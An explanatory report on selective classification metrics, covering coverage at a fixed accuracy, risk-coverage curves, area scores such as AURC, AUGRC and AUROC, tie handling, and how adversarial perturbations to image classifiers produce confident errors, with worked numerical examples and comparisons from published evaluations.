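# Selective Classification Metrics Under Adversarial Attack: Coverage at a Fixed Accuracy and Related Measures

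## What do coverage, selective accuracy and adversarial attack mean?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or scanned letters, into a fixed list of classes. A selective classifier may also abstain, giving no label when its confidence is too low. Its coverage is the share of inputs that it labels, and its selective accuracy is the share of those labels that are correct. Raising one usually lowers the other, because a classifier can become more accurate by labelling only the easy inputs. Coverage at a fixed accuracy is the largest share of inputs that a classifier can label while keeping its selective accuracy at or above a stated target.

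These measures come from work on test data that nobody has tampered with. An attacker can alter an input so that the model mislabels it, often with high confidence. A selective classifier uses that confidence to decide when to abstain, so an attack can both cause an error and keep the classifier from abstaining.

### A classifier and a rule for abstaining

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write a selective classifier as a pair (f, g). The classifier f has a label for every input x. The selection rule g determines whether the system gives that label out. It compares a confidence score κ(x) with a confidence threshold θ:

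g(x) = 1 (accept) if κ(x) ≥ θ, and g(x) = 0 (abstain) otherwise.

The usual confidence score is the largest softmax probability. The last layer of a neural network produces one raw number per class. The softmax function raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive values that sum to 1. Raw outputs of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network predicts the first class with a confidence score of 0.67.

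The score looks like a probability but need not be one. Geifman and El-Yaniv require only that it rank predictions from more to less trustworthy. Squaring every softmax score and the threshold would leave the same inputs accepted. If the ranking is bad, high-confidence errors mix with low-confidence correct answers and no threshold separates the two cleanly, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025) describe in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*

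Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiments show how much the choice of score matters. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they compared the softmax score with a score from MC-dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with some units randomly switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. At 60% coverage, the error rate among accepted images was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with MC-dropout.

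Some papers reverse the inequality. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), for example, accepts an input when the score is at or below the threshold, which is the natural convention for a score that measures uncertainty. In this report, a high score always means high confidence.

### The formulas

Take a test set of N inputs x₁ to x_N with true labels y₁ to y_N, and let ℓᵢ be 1 if f(xᵢ) is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then:

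coverage = Σᵢ g(xᵢ) / N

selective risk = Σᵢ ℓᵢ g(xᵢ) / Σᵢ g(xᵢ)

selective accuracy = 1 − selective risk

Coverage is the fraction of inputs that the classifier accepts, and selective risk is the fraction of accepted inputs that it misclassifies. Selective accuracy equals ordinary accuracy when θ is low enough for the classifier to accept every input. If θ is so high that it accepts none, selective accuracy is undefined because its denominator is zero, and Rabanser and Papernot set it to 0 by convention. Plotting selective risk against coverage as θ varies gives the risk-coverage curve.

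Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly when it must answer every time. With a threshold of 0.8, it accepts 700 images and gets 686 of them right. Coverage is 70%, selective accuracy is 98% and selective risk is 2%. The threshold withholds 86 of the 100 errors, but it also withholds 214 correct answers.

Real classifiers can do better than this invented one. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and it was 93.54% accurate when it answered every time. They then chose a threshold to hold the error rate to 1%. On test images not used to choose the threshold, the network labelled 78.56% of the images, and 0.92% of those labels were wrong.

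The reject option is much older than deep learning. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading badly printed characters as a statistical decision and sought the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" and analysed the trade-off between risk and coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the approach to deep networks in 2017.

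### The other meaning of "coverage"

In conformal prediction, "coverage" has a different meaning. A conformal predictor returns a set of labels for each input, such as {lynx, bobcat}, and its coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label. The two senses can appear in the same work, as they do in Rabanser's thesis.

Conformal coverage and selective coverage can differ completely. A conformal predictor that returns every possible label for every input has 100% conformal coverage but gives the user no information. Selective coverage is 100% whenever a classifier never abstains, even if every label it gives is wrong. From here on, coverage means the share of inputs that the classifier labels.

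### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has chosen or altered to make a model fail. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a much-reprinted illustration using GoogLeNet, an image classifier. GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern of noise, it labelled the altered image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person sees no change. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the picture with these figures.

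Goodfellow and colleagues computed the noise in one step. For each number in the image, they worked out whether a small increase would raise or lower the model's loss, the quantity J that measures how badly the output fits the true label. They then moved every number by the same small amount, ε (epsilon), in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

For the panda, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" starts from a linear model to explain why such a small change is enough. If the model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, the attack shifts the output by εmn. No single input changes by more than ε, but the output shift grows with n, and a photograph has many inputs.

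Any claim about resistance to attack needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and which changes the attacker may make. An attacker may have the complete model, as the one-step method requires, or only some access to its outputs. Keeping the model secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can prepare an adversarial example on a substitute. Goodfellow and colleagues note that different models, trained on different data, often misclassify the same example. The attacker does not always need to edit the digital file, either. OpenAI describes an adversarial picture of a washer that a classifier labelled "safe" even when the picture was printed on plain paper and photographed with a smartphone.

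As for the permitted changes, most research uses a norm bound. The attacker starts from a test input x and may submit any x′ within distance ε of it:

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

The subscript p specifies how distance is measured. With p = ∞, no pixel value may change by more than ε; with p = 2, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. *Parseval Networks* (2017) defines the adversarial example as the point within this limit where the model's loss is largest, and treats ε as the strength of the adversary. A larger ε makes errors more likely but also makes the tampering easier for a person to notice, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) points out. Accuracy under attack is therefore hard to interpret without both ε and p.

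When ε is small, the norm bound lets the evaluator keep the original label, because the altered picture still shows what the original showed. But the bound also excludes much of what a real attacker could do. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) point out in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* that a defence against small changes to every pixel does not protect against a small rotation of the image. They proposed letting the attacker submit any image, provided that human judges agree on what it shows. Such an image need not lie near a labelled test image, so people have to supply the true label each time.

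### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still labels correctly under every change the attack tries. In its usual form, the measure doesn't account for abstention.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of unaltered images and 99% of images altered by the one-step attack with ε = 0.25. For a linear model of this kind, the one-step attack finds the worst change that the bound allows, so robust accuracy can be calculated exactly. It was 1%, compared with 98.4% accuracy on unaltered images.

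Deep networks offer no such certainty, because an attack searches for a damaging change and may miss one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore normally an upper limit on the true value, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. For this reason, *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) uses AutoAttack, a standard package that runs several strong attacks without hand-tuning. Even when ε and p are the same, two robust accuracies are comparable only if the attacks used to measure them were similarly thorough.

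### Confident errors

A confident error is a wrong label whose confidence score is at or above the threshold, so the classifier gives it out instead of abstaining. In the panda example, the attack produces a confident error at any threshold between 57.7% and 99.3%. GoogLeNet then withholds its correct label for the original photograph but gives out the wrong label for the altered copy. In the same paper, a neural network for handwritten digits also misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images at ε = 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

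When a person or a fallback system can take over, a confident error is worse than an abstention because it doesn't prompt either to step in. Brown and colleagues give the example of a home assistant that mishears the recipient of a private message. It can ask for confirmation if its confidence is low, but if it is wrongly confident, it sends the message to a stranger. In Rabanser's medical example, a diagnostic model that is unsure about a tumour can refer the scan to a radiologist. Sournac and colleagues call the confident errors that the confidence check misses "silent failures".

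The advantage depends on the fallback being ready. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's example, a self-driving system hands control to the human driver when it meets a situation it cannot handle, so the driver needs to be awake.

Rabanser, following Chow, compares answering with abstaining by assigning a penalty of 0 to a correct label, 1 to a wrong label and a fixed amount c to an abstention. If the label is right with probability p, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the classifier should answer only when p is at least 1 − c. With c = 0.1, that means at least a 90% chance of being right. The rule works if p is a true probability. For the altered panda, using the softmax score as p would have given an expected penalty of 0.007 for answering, but the actual penalty was 1.

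Costs are also hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv doubt that anyone could assign a sensible cost to disengaging an autopilot, and they prefer to let the user choose an acceptable error rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model, in which the best selective classifier is the one with the largest coverage among those whose selective risk does not exceed the user's limit.

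## How is coverage at a fixed accuracy calculated?

The calculation uses the predicted label, confidence score and true label for every test input. The evaluator sorts the predictions from most to least confident and works down the list. After each prediction, they record the share of the test set covered so far and the accuracy on that share. *VB* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about what is visible in an image, uses this procedure.

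Call the top k predictions on the list a prefix of length k. With N test inputs, and with ℓ₍ᵢ₎ equal to 1 if the i-th most confident prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right:

coverage = k / N

running accuracy a(k) = 1 − (ℓ₍₁₎ + … + ℓ₍ₖ₎) / k

If no two scores are equal, setting the confidence threshold at the k-th score accepts exactly this prefix, so a(k) is the selective accuracy at that threshold. The two measures are then:

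coverage at a fixed accuracy t (Cov@Acc) = the largest k / N for which a(k) ≥ t

accuracy at a fixed coverage c (Acc@Cov) = a(k) for k = cN

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, and all are right except the 5th, 9th and 10th most confident.

| Rank by confidence | Result | Right so far | Coverage | Running accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | right | 2 | 20% | 100% |
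| 3 | right | 3 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | right | 4 | 40% | 100% |
| 5 | wrong | 4 | 50% | 80% |
| 6 | right | 5 | 60% | 83.3% |
| 7 | right | 6 | 70% | 85.7% |
| 8 | right | 7 | 80% | 87.5% |
| 9 | wrong | 7 | 90% | 77.8% |
| 10 | wrong | 7 | 100% | 70% |

For a target accuracy of 85%, the longest qualifying prefix has eight predictions, so coverage is 80%. For a target of 90%, coverage is 40%. Accuracy at 80% coverage is 87.5%.

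### Reading both measures off the curve

The risk-coverage curve plots the same table, with selective risk (one minus running accuracy) on the vertical axis. Risk is zero up to 40% coverage, rises to 20% at the fifth prediction, falls to 12.5% at 80% coverage and ends at 30%. Coverage at 85% accuracy is the coverage at the rightmost point on the curve where risk is 15% or less. Accuracy at 80% coverage is one minus the risk at that coverage.

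Many papers state the target as a risk instead of an accuracy. Coverage at 5% risk is the same as coverage at 95% accuracy. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022) measures the maximum coverage at a given risk, and *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) reports it at 1, 5, 10 and 20% risk. The similarly titled *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) fixes coverage instead and reports the risk at 80% and 90%. The abbreviations are easy to misread. "Cov@90" is the coverage at 90% accuracy, "Acc@90" is the accuracy at 90% coverage, and "C@10" usually means the coverage at 10% risk.

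The exact wording of the definition can also change the result. *ASPEST* (2023), a paper on combining selective prediction with active learning, requires accuracy at or above the target. In the ten-prediction example, this gives 80% coverage at a target of 87.5%, but coverage would be 40% if accuracy had to be above the target. For the other measure, *ASPEST* takes the highest accuracy at any coverage of at least c. At c = 50% that is 87.5%, which the classifier reaches by answering eight inputs. Answering only the top five would give 80%.

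Coverage also depends on which questions are counted in the denominator. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods only on questions where every method gave a valid answer, since an invalid answer has no defined confidence score. That makes the comparison fair, but coverage is then a share of the remaining questions. If 100 of 1,000 questions drop out, 80% coverage of the rest is 72% of the original set.

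### When accuracy falls and then recovers

Each right answer raises the running accuracy unless it is already 100%, and each wrong answer lowers it unless it is already zero. The curve is therefore jagged on any finite test set, even when the confidence score is good. In the example, accuracy drops below 85% at the fifth prediction and is back above it by the seventh.

A program that goes down the list and stops at the first failure would report 40% coverage at the 85% target instead of the correct 80%. A binary search on running accuracy gives the same wrong answer, because accuracy is 80% at the fifth prediction and the search then discards every longer prefix. A program can avoid this error by starting with the full list and removing predictions from the end until the accuracy of the rest meets the target. At a 90% target all of these methods give 40%, so agreement at one target doesn't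 prove that two programs calculate the same thing.

Published definitions can be ambiguous. *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023) uses the "largest consecutive subset" of questions that the model can answer within the risk limit. This could mean the longest prefix that meets the limit, or the longest one for which every shorter prefix also meets it. The second, stricter reading is defensible on a small test set, where risk may fall back within the limit by luck, but it is a different measure and should have its own name.

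Accuracy can fall sharply as coverage decreases, well beyond small fluctuations. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) measured language models' accuracy at several levels of coverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 92.7% at full coverage to 98.7% on the 30% of items where it was most confident. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 85.3% at full coverage to 55.1% at 30% and 11.3% at 10%. Its coverage at 85% accuracy is 100%, because answering everything meets the target. A program that increased coverage from zero and stopped when accuracy first fell below 85% would report less than 10%. Neither figure alone shows that the model's most confident answers were mostly wrong, which is a good reason to publish the curve as well.

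*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) uses selective classification as a test case. It looks for a threshold that keeps accuracy at 90% on ImageNet without assuming that a stricter threshold always gives higher accuracy.

### Tied confidence scores

Coverage moves in steps of 1/N only if no two predictions have the same score, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) notes. A threshold accepts either all tied predictions or none of them.

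Suppose the 8th and 9th predictions in the example have the same score. Then no threshold accepts exactly eight predictions, and accepting nine gives 77.8% accuracy. Coverage at 85% accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, although the classifier's labels haven't changed. If the evaluator breaks the tie at random instead, coverage is 80% when the correct prediction comes first and 70% when the wrong one does.

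*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), which studies selective prediction for rare diseases, measures the coverage a rule actually produces, including any effect of ties. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* breaks ties at random and applies the same rule to every method. Random tie-breaking is fine for comparing rankings, but a deployed system with a plain threshold can't reproduce it. For a claim about such a system, tied predictions should be accepted or rejected together.

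Ties matter most when confidence scores are coarse. If a language model outputs its confidence as a round number, hundreds of answers may share one score, and coverage can jump by tens of percentage points when the threshold crosses that score.

### Targets that no threshold meets

If the most confident prediction in the example is also wrong, running accuracy starts at 0% and never gets above 75%. No threshold meets the 85% target, so one extra error reduces coverage at 85% accuracy from 80% to zero. Accuracy at 80% coverage drops only from 87.5% to 75%.

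If no threshold meets the target accuracy, the evaluator should report zero coverage. *ASPEST* allows an infinite threshold, which accepts nothing and by convention has 0% coverage and 100% accuracy, so the zero follows from the definition. Rabanser and Papernot's convention assigns zero accuracy when nothing is accepted, so it needs a separate rule that an unmet target means zero coverage. *Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) treats the risk of an empty set as undefined and its coverage as zero, and warns against reporting a misleading error of zero.

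Leaving out datasets where a classifier misses the target accuracy overstates its average coverage. If a model reaches 60% coverage on three datasets and misses the target on a fourth, which counts as 0%, its average coverage is 45%. Without the fourth dataset, the average is 60%. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) leaves out points with fewer than 50 accepted predictions because risk estimates from so few answers vary too much to interpret. That makes sense for drawing a curve, but it doesn't justify dropping a model's failure from a table of coverage at a fixed accuracy.

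Without ties, coverage is exactly zero only if the most confident prediction is wrong. Otherwise the first prefix has 100% accuracy and meets any target. A very small coverage is therefore barely more informative than zero. Strict targets also make the measure sensitive to individual errors. A prefix with one error needs at least 100 predictions to reach 99% accuracy and 1,000 to reach 99.9%. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) warns that coverage at a very low risk becomes noisy because individual overconfident answers weigh more.

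Some targets are out of reach for any confidence score. Abstaining doesn't create right answers, so a prefix can't contain more of them than the whole test set does. If the classifier's accuracy at full coverage is p, then:

coverage at accuracy t ≤ p / t

*One Score, Two Decisions* uses this limit as a test to run before trying to improve the confidence score. In the ten-prediction example p is 70%, so coverage at 85% accuracy can't exceed 82.4%, which allows at most eight of the ten predictions. The ranking in the table already achieves that, even with an error in fifth place. At a 90% target the best possible coverage is 70% and the ranking reaches only 40%, so a better confidence score could raise coverage at 90% but not at 85%.

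### The measures in published evaluations

*Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (Choi, Tajwar and colleagues, 2023) reports both measures at 90, 95 and 99%. Its method, DCM, fine-tunes a trained network to be less confident on validation images it misclassified. One of the test sets mixes 4,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images with 4,000 corrupted ones. The table compares DCM with the usual softmax score and with MaxLogit, which uses the network's largest output before the softmax.

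| Method | Accuracy at full coverage | Acc@90 | Cov@90 | Cov@95 | Cov@99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 75.8% | 80.4% | 72.4% | 60.6% | 27.4% |
| MaxLogit | 75.7% | 80.4% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 10.1% |
| DCM | 77.0% | 82.0% | 75.2% | 63.8% | 43.6% |

The softmax score and MaxLogit are tied on accuracy at 90% coverage, but at a 99% accuracy target, the softmax score lets the network answer almost three times as many inputs. Accuracy at 90% coverage doesn't reflect this difference because the network labels about 76% of inputs correctly, so any ranking has to accept many errors to reach 90% coverage. Coverage at 99% accuracy depends on the highest-ranked inputs, where MaxLogit includes more errors.

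The choice of target accuracy can also reverse a comparison. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs whose backgrounds can mislead a classifier, DCM covers 88.2% of the test images at 90% accuracy, against 87.2% for a rival method called self-adaptive training. At 95% accuracy, self-adaptive training covers more, with 70.0% against DCM's 66.5%, and at 99% it covers 34.4% against 29.8%. On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, every method is more than 94% accurate without abstaining, so a 90% target gives them all 100% coverage and can't distinguish them.

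The limit p / t is also useful for checking published tables. For the softmax score on lymph-node scans from a hospital outside the training data, Choi and colleagues report 63.1% accuracy at full coverage and 68.8% at 99% coverage. Withholding 1% of the predictions can raise accuracy from 63.1% to at most 63.7%, so the two figures can't describe the same predictions. The CIFAR-10 figures above pass this check.

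More recently, *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) added a selector, a separate model that scores answers to questions about images. The selector is given the answer and the parts of the image that the answering model zoomed in on. It estimates whether the answer is correct, whether the model zoomed in on the right place and whether the image crop supports the answer. The confidence score is a weighted sum of these estimates.

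The SIEVES paper reports coverage at risk limits from 1% to 30%. On V* Bench, a set of questions about high-resolution photographs, Gemini-3-Pro answers 94.3% correctly with the zoom tool. This is just short of the 95% accuracy that a 5% risk limit requires, so a good ranking should have to withhold very few answers. At that limit, coverage is 95.0% with the SIEVES selector and 40.7% with a selector trained only to predict correctness. Both selectors rank the same answers, so the difference in coverage comes entirely from the order in which they rank them.

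The simpler selector's coverage averages 77.6% over seven risk limits, against 85.6% for SIEVES, so the result doesn't show that it is useless. The gap is 54 points at one target but 8 on average, partly because Gemini-3-Pro meets every limit from 10% upwards without abstaining. Rodriguez and Rohrbach omit such trivial cases from their main chart, but their results table includes zeros, such as the one for OpenAI's o3 with the simpler selector on V* Bench at 5% risk.

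### Average accuracy is not a minimum for each answer

A 95% accuracy target applies to the accepted answers as a group, so any one of them may have a higher or lower chance of being right.

If 90 of a classifier's 100 answers each have a 99% chance of being right and the other ten each have a 60% chance, the expected number of right answers is 89.1 + 6 = 95.1, so full coverage meets a 95% accuracy target on average. But each of the ten weaker answers has a 40% chance of being wrong. If every answer had to have at least a 95% chance of being right, the classifier would have to withhold those ten, which would lower its coverage to 90% and raise its expected accuracy to 99%.

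Coverage at a fixed accuracy rewards a classifier for answering inputs it would probably get wrong, as long as its overall accuracy on the inputs it answers stays at or above the target. Chow's rule doesn't allow this, because it applies to each input separately.

*ShiftGuard* (2026) gives counts that show the difference in a real classifier. It ranks 10,000 test images from lowest to highest entropy, a measure of how widely the softmax output spreads over the classes. The top 8,000 images contain 98 errors and the top 9,000 contain 281, so accuracy at 90% coverage is 96.9%, above a 95% target. But 183 of those 281 errors fall in the thousand images between 80% and 90% coverage, where the classifier is only 81.7% accurate. It makes 427 errors on the last thousand images, an accuracy of 57.3%.

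By these counts, coverage at 95% accuracy is more than 90%. *ShiftGuard* reports 84.82% coverage at a 5% risk target, with an observed error rate of 2.05%. Its figure is lower because it set the threshold beforehand on 1,000 separate images, and that threshold was stricter than the test images required. Reading coverage off the test curve gives the best possible result because the evaluator already knows which answers are right.

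## How does it differ from scores that average over the whole curve?

Coverage at a fixed accuracy depends on one point of the risk-coverage curve. The curves of two confidence scores can cross, so researchers often want to compare the scores using one number for the whole curve instead. In *Robustness and uncertainty*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) ranked the same classifier's predictions on a breast cancer dataset by the entropy of the predicted probabilities and by how much the model could change before its prediction did. Which ranking was better depended on how many cases the classifier rejected, so they averaged accuracy over every rejection rate. The average was 0.9968 for entropy and 0.9961 for the other score, but these averages don't show at which rejection rates entropy is worse.

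### Three summaries

Let E(k) be the number of errors among the k most confident predictions on a test set of N inputs. Three summaries are in common use:

AURC (area under the risk-coverage curve) = the average of E(k) / k over k = 1 to N

AUGRC (area under the generalized risk-coverage curve) = the average of E(k) / N over k = 1 to N

AUROC (for failure detection) = the share of right-wrong pairs of predictions in which the right one has the higher confidence score

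AURC is the mean selective risk over all coverages. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv introduced it in 2018, and it is the most widely used area score. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing it with AUGRC, which divides the number of errors among accepted inputs by all N inputs instead of only the accepted ones. AUGRC is therefore the average share of all inputs that are accepted but misclassified. Lower is better for both scores.

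AUROC here measures how well the confidence score separates right predictions from wrong ones, rather than two classes such as healthy and ill, as in its more familiar use. Higher is better, and random confidence scores give 50%.

In the ten-prediction example from the previous section, the 5th, 9th and 10th predictions are wrong. AURC is the average of the selective risks at the ten coverages, which is 11.6%. The values of E(k) add up to 9, so AUGRC is 9 / 100, or 9%. Pairing each of the seven right predictions with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. The right prediction ranks higher in 18 of them, so AUROC is 85.7%.

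AURC depends on accuracy and, above all, on keeping errors out of the top of the confidence ranking. A poor AURC can therefore come from many errors or from just a few at high confidence. AUGRC also depends on accuracy and ranking, but it doesn't show the error rate a user would face at any particular threshold. AUROC measures ranking alone, so it doesn't show how many errors there are.

AURC and AUGRC can also use a graded loss, whereas AUROC needs each prediction to be either right or wrong. This matters because accuracy is often a poor measure when classes are imbalanced or when a model labels every pixel of an image, as *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) points out.

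### Accuracy and ranking in AUGRC

AUGRC follows directly from accuracy and AUROC. To see why, draw two test inputs x and z at random and set the threshold at z's confidence score. Since z is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking, this amounts to picking a coverage at random. AUGRC is then the chance that x is an error and ranks above z. That can happen in two ways:

- The classifier is wrong on x and right on z. This has probability (1 − acc) × acc, and x then ranks above z with probability 1 − AUROC.
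- The classifier is wrong on both. This has probability (1 − acc)², and x ranks above z half the time.

Adding the two gives:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2

Traub and colleagues derive the same formula, but in words they describe AUGRC as the probability that two random inputs are both misclassified, or that one is misclassified and ranks above the other, correctly classified input. That probability is twice the formula's value because it ignores which input was drawn first.

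Published figures fit the formula. One model in the benchmark by Sournac and colleagues has an accuracy of 87.62% and an AUROC of 86.87%:

0.1313 × 0.8762 × 0.1238 + 0.1238² / 2 = 0.0142 + 0.0077 = 0.0219

The benchmark reports an AUGRC of 2.19%. Of that, 0.77 points would remain even if every correct prediction were ranked above every wrong one by confidence, and 1.42 points come from errors in the ranking. Random confidence scores would have given 6.19%.

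The formula and the average differ slightly on a very small test set. For the ten predictions, the formula gives 7.5% instead of 9% because a threshold set exactly at an error's score gets only half weight. The difference is (1 − acc) / 2N, which is at most 0.005 percentage points on 10,000 inputs.

### Why AUROC can favour a less accurate model

Suppose the classifier in the ten-prediction example also gets the 8th prediction wrong. Its accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, but its AUROC rises from 85.7% to 91.7%, because the new error ranks below all six remaining correct predictions and is therefore easy to detect. AURC and AUGRC get worse, rising to 14.9% and 12%.

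The same thing happens with real classifiers. Under attack, one of Sournac and colleagues' models has an accuracy of 37.63% and an AUROC of 99.25%, while another has an accuracy of 56.15% and an AUROC of 95.93%. AUROC therefore ranks the less accurate model higher. AUGRC, for which lower is better, reverses the order, with 19.63% for the less accurate model and 10.62% for the other. Even a perfect ranking would only lower the less accurate model's AUGRC to 19.45%.

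AUROC is still useful because an area score favours classifiers that are accurate at full coverage, which can hide a poor confidence score. Rabanser and Papernot describe how other researchers recommended AUROC to avoid this. The formula implies that AUROC and AUGRC can rank two classifiers differently only when their accuracies differ, so they must agree when comparing two confidence scores for the same predicted labels.

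### The case against AURC

The objection to AURC is that it gives too much weight to a few errors at the top of the ranking. An error at rank r adds 1/r to the selective risk of the shortest prefix that includes it, 1/(r + 1) to the next, and so on, so an error near the top has a large effect on short prefixes. With 10,000 test inputs, an error at rank 1 adds about 14 times as much to AURC as an error at rank 5,000, but only about twice as much to AUGRC.

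Traub and colleagues trace the problem to selective risk, the error rate among the predictions a system accepts. It is useful to a patient who wants to know how much to trust a diagnosis the system has already accepted. But averaging it over all coverages gives the error rate among the ten most confident predictions the same weight as the error rate among all 10,000.

Their example on CIFAR-10 compares two confidence scores. One comes from Deep Gamblers, a method that trains a network to predict and abstain together, and the other is the entropy of the predictions from MC-dropout. The Deep Gamblers network is more accurate and its score ranks predictions better, yet AURC rates MC-dropout as better because of a handful of the Deep Gamblers network's 446 errors. Four of them fall within the most confident 27% of predictions, or about 2,700 images, so selective accuracy at that coverage is still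 above 99.8%.

The images behind these confident errors are ambiguous or mislabelled. A network can therefore rank below another under AURC because of labelling mistakes in the test set. Coverage at a very strict accuracy target has the same weakness.

The choice of area score often affects how confidence scores rank. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, the Deep Gamblers score moved from eighth place to third.

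AURC's emphasis on errors among the most confident predictions is reasonable for a user who plans to accept only the top few percent. But that user can measure selective accuracy at that coverage directly.

### The distance from a perfect ordering

An area score also depends on how well any ranking could have done. Rabanser and Papernot therefore compare a classifier with a perfect ordering, which places all right predictions before all wrong ones. The limit from the previous section gives its selective accuracy: 100% up to coverage p, the accuracy at full coverage, and p / c at any higher coverage c. The selective classification gap is the difference between this and the classifier's actual selective accuracy:

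Δ(c) = selective accuracy of the perfect ordering at c − actual selective accuracy at c

In the ten-prediction example, the gap is 20 percentage points at 50% coverage and zero at 80%. The average gap over all coverages is the excess AURC (E-AURC), which equals the classifier's AURC minus that of a perfect ordering, here 11.6% − 6.5% = 5.1%. Researchers introduced E-AURC to remove the effect of accuracy, but Traub and colleagues cite later work showing that it still depends on accuracy.

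Rabanser and Papernot show that five sources of error together limit how large the gap can be:

- Some inputs don't determine their label, so even the best possible classifier would get some of them wrong.
- The model may be too simple to learn the best decision rule.
- The confidence score may rank predictions badly.
- A finite test set introduces random error.
- Training may stop short of the best solution, or the test data may differ from the training data.

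The sum of these sources is an upper limit on the gap, not an exact breakdown of it. The sources also interact, since a larger model may be better at both labeling and ranking inputs. A perfect ordering requires knowing which labels are right, so no real confidence score can reach it when some labels are inherently unpredictable.

In their experiments, larger networks came closer to the perfect ordering on CIFAR-100 and on a set of car photographs. The gap widened when human labellers disagreed about the images, when the researchers corrupted CIFAR-10 images more severely, and when they tested a cancer detector on tissue scans from a different hospital system.

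Calibration adjusts confidence scores so that, for example, 80% of the predictions with a score of 0.8 are right. An adjustment that preserves the order of the scores can't change the gap, because the classifier still accepts the same inputs at each coverage. Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax. This can reorder some predictions, but on CIFAR-100 it improved calibration and left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed the ranking.

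The same applies to coverage at a fixed accuracy. A developer who wants more coverage at 99% accuracy needs better labels or a better ranking, and recalibrating the probabilities alone will do little. Calibration can even reduce coverage if it creates ties, as histogram binning does by giving many predictions the same score.

### Two models that change places

Two hypothetical classifiers each get 900 of 1,000 test inputs right. Model A is wrong on its five most confident predictions, right on the next 900 and wrong on the last 95. Model B is right on its 800 most confident predictions and then alternates between right and wrong over the last 200.

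| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at full coverage | 90% | 90% | equal |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 94.5% | A |
| AUGRC | 0.955% | 1.000% | A |
| AURC | 3.57% | 1.07% | B |
| Coverage at 99% accuracy | 90.9% | 81.7% | A |
| Coverage at 99.5% accuracy | 0% | 80.9% | B |

AURC rates model B much better than model A, although model A can answer 92 more inputs at 99% accuracy. Model A's five confident errors account for 3.1 of its 3.57 AURC points. Those errors have little effect on its coverage at 99% accuracy, because 900 correct predictions follow them. Both models have the same overall accuracy and model A has the higher AUROC, so this example also shows the fault that Traub and colleagues find in AURC.

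Model A loses its advantage if the target accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5%. Its lowest selective risk is 0.55% (5 errors in 905 predictions), so no threshold meets the new target. Its coverage therefore falls from 90.9% to zero, while Model B's hardly changes.

### A single operating point or an area?

Coverage at a fixed accuracy is more useful than an area score for a known deployment. If a hospital requires at least 99% of automated labels to be right, it can use this measure to work out how many cases will still need a doctor. It can't get that figure from an area score. Traub and colleagues accept that fixed operating points suit particular applications, but they argue that researchers developing general methods need a score that doesn't depend on one threshold. They compare this to medical tests, which researchers would not judge by sensitivity at a single specificity.

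Most of the thresholds that these scores average over may be irrelevant to the user. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* interprets AURC as the expected selective risk when someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random, which no hospital would do. In the example, about 99% of model B's AURC comes from coverages above 81.7%, where the model no longer meets the 99% accuracy target. A user with that target would never choose those thresholds.

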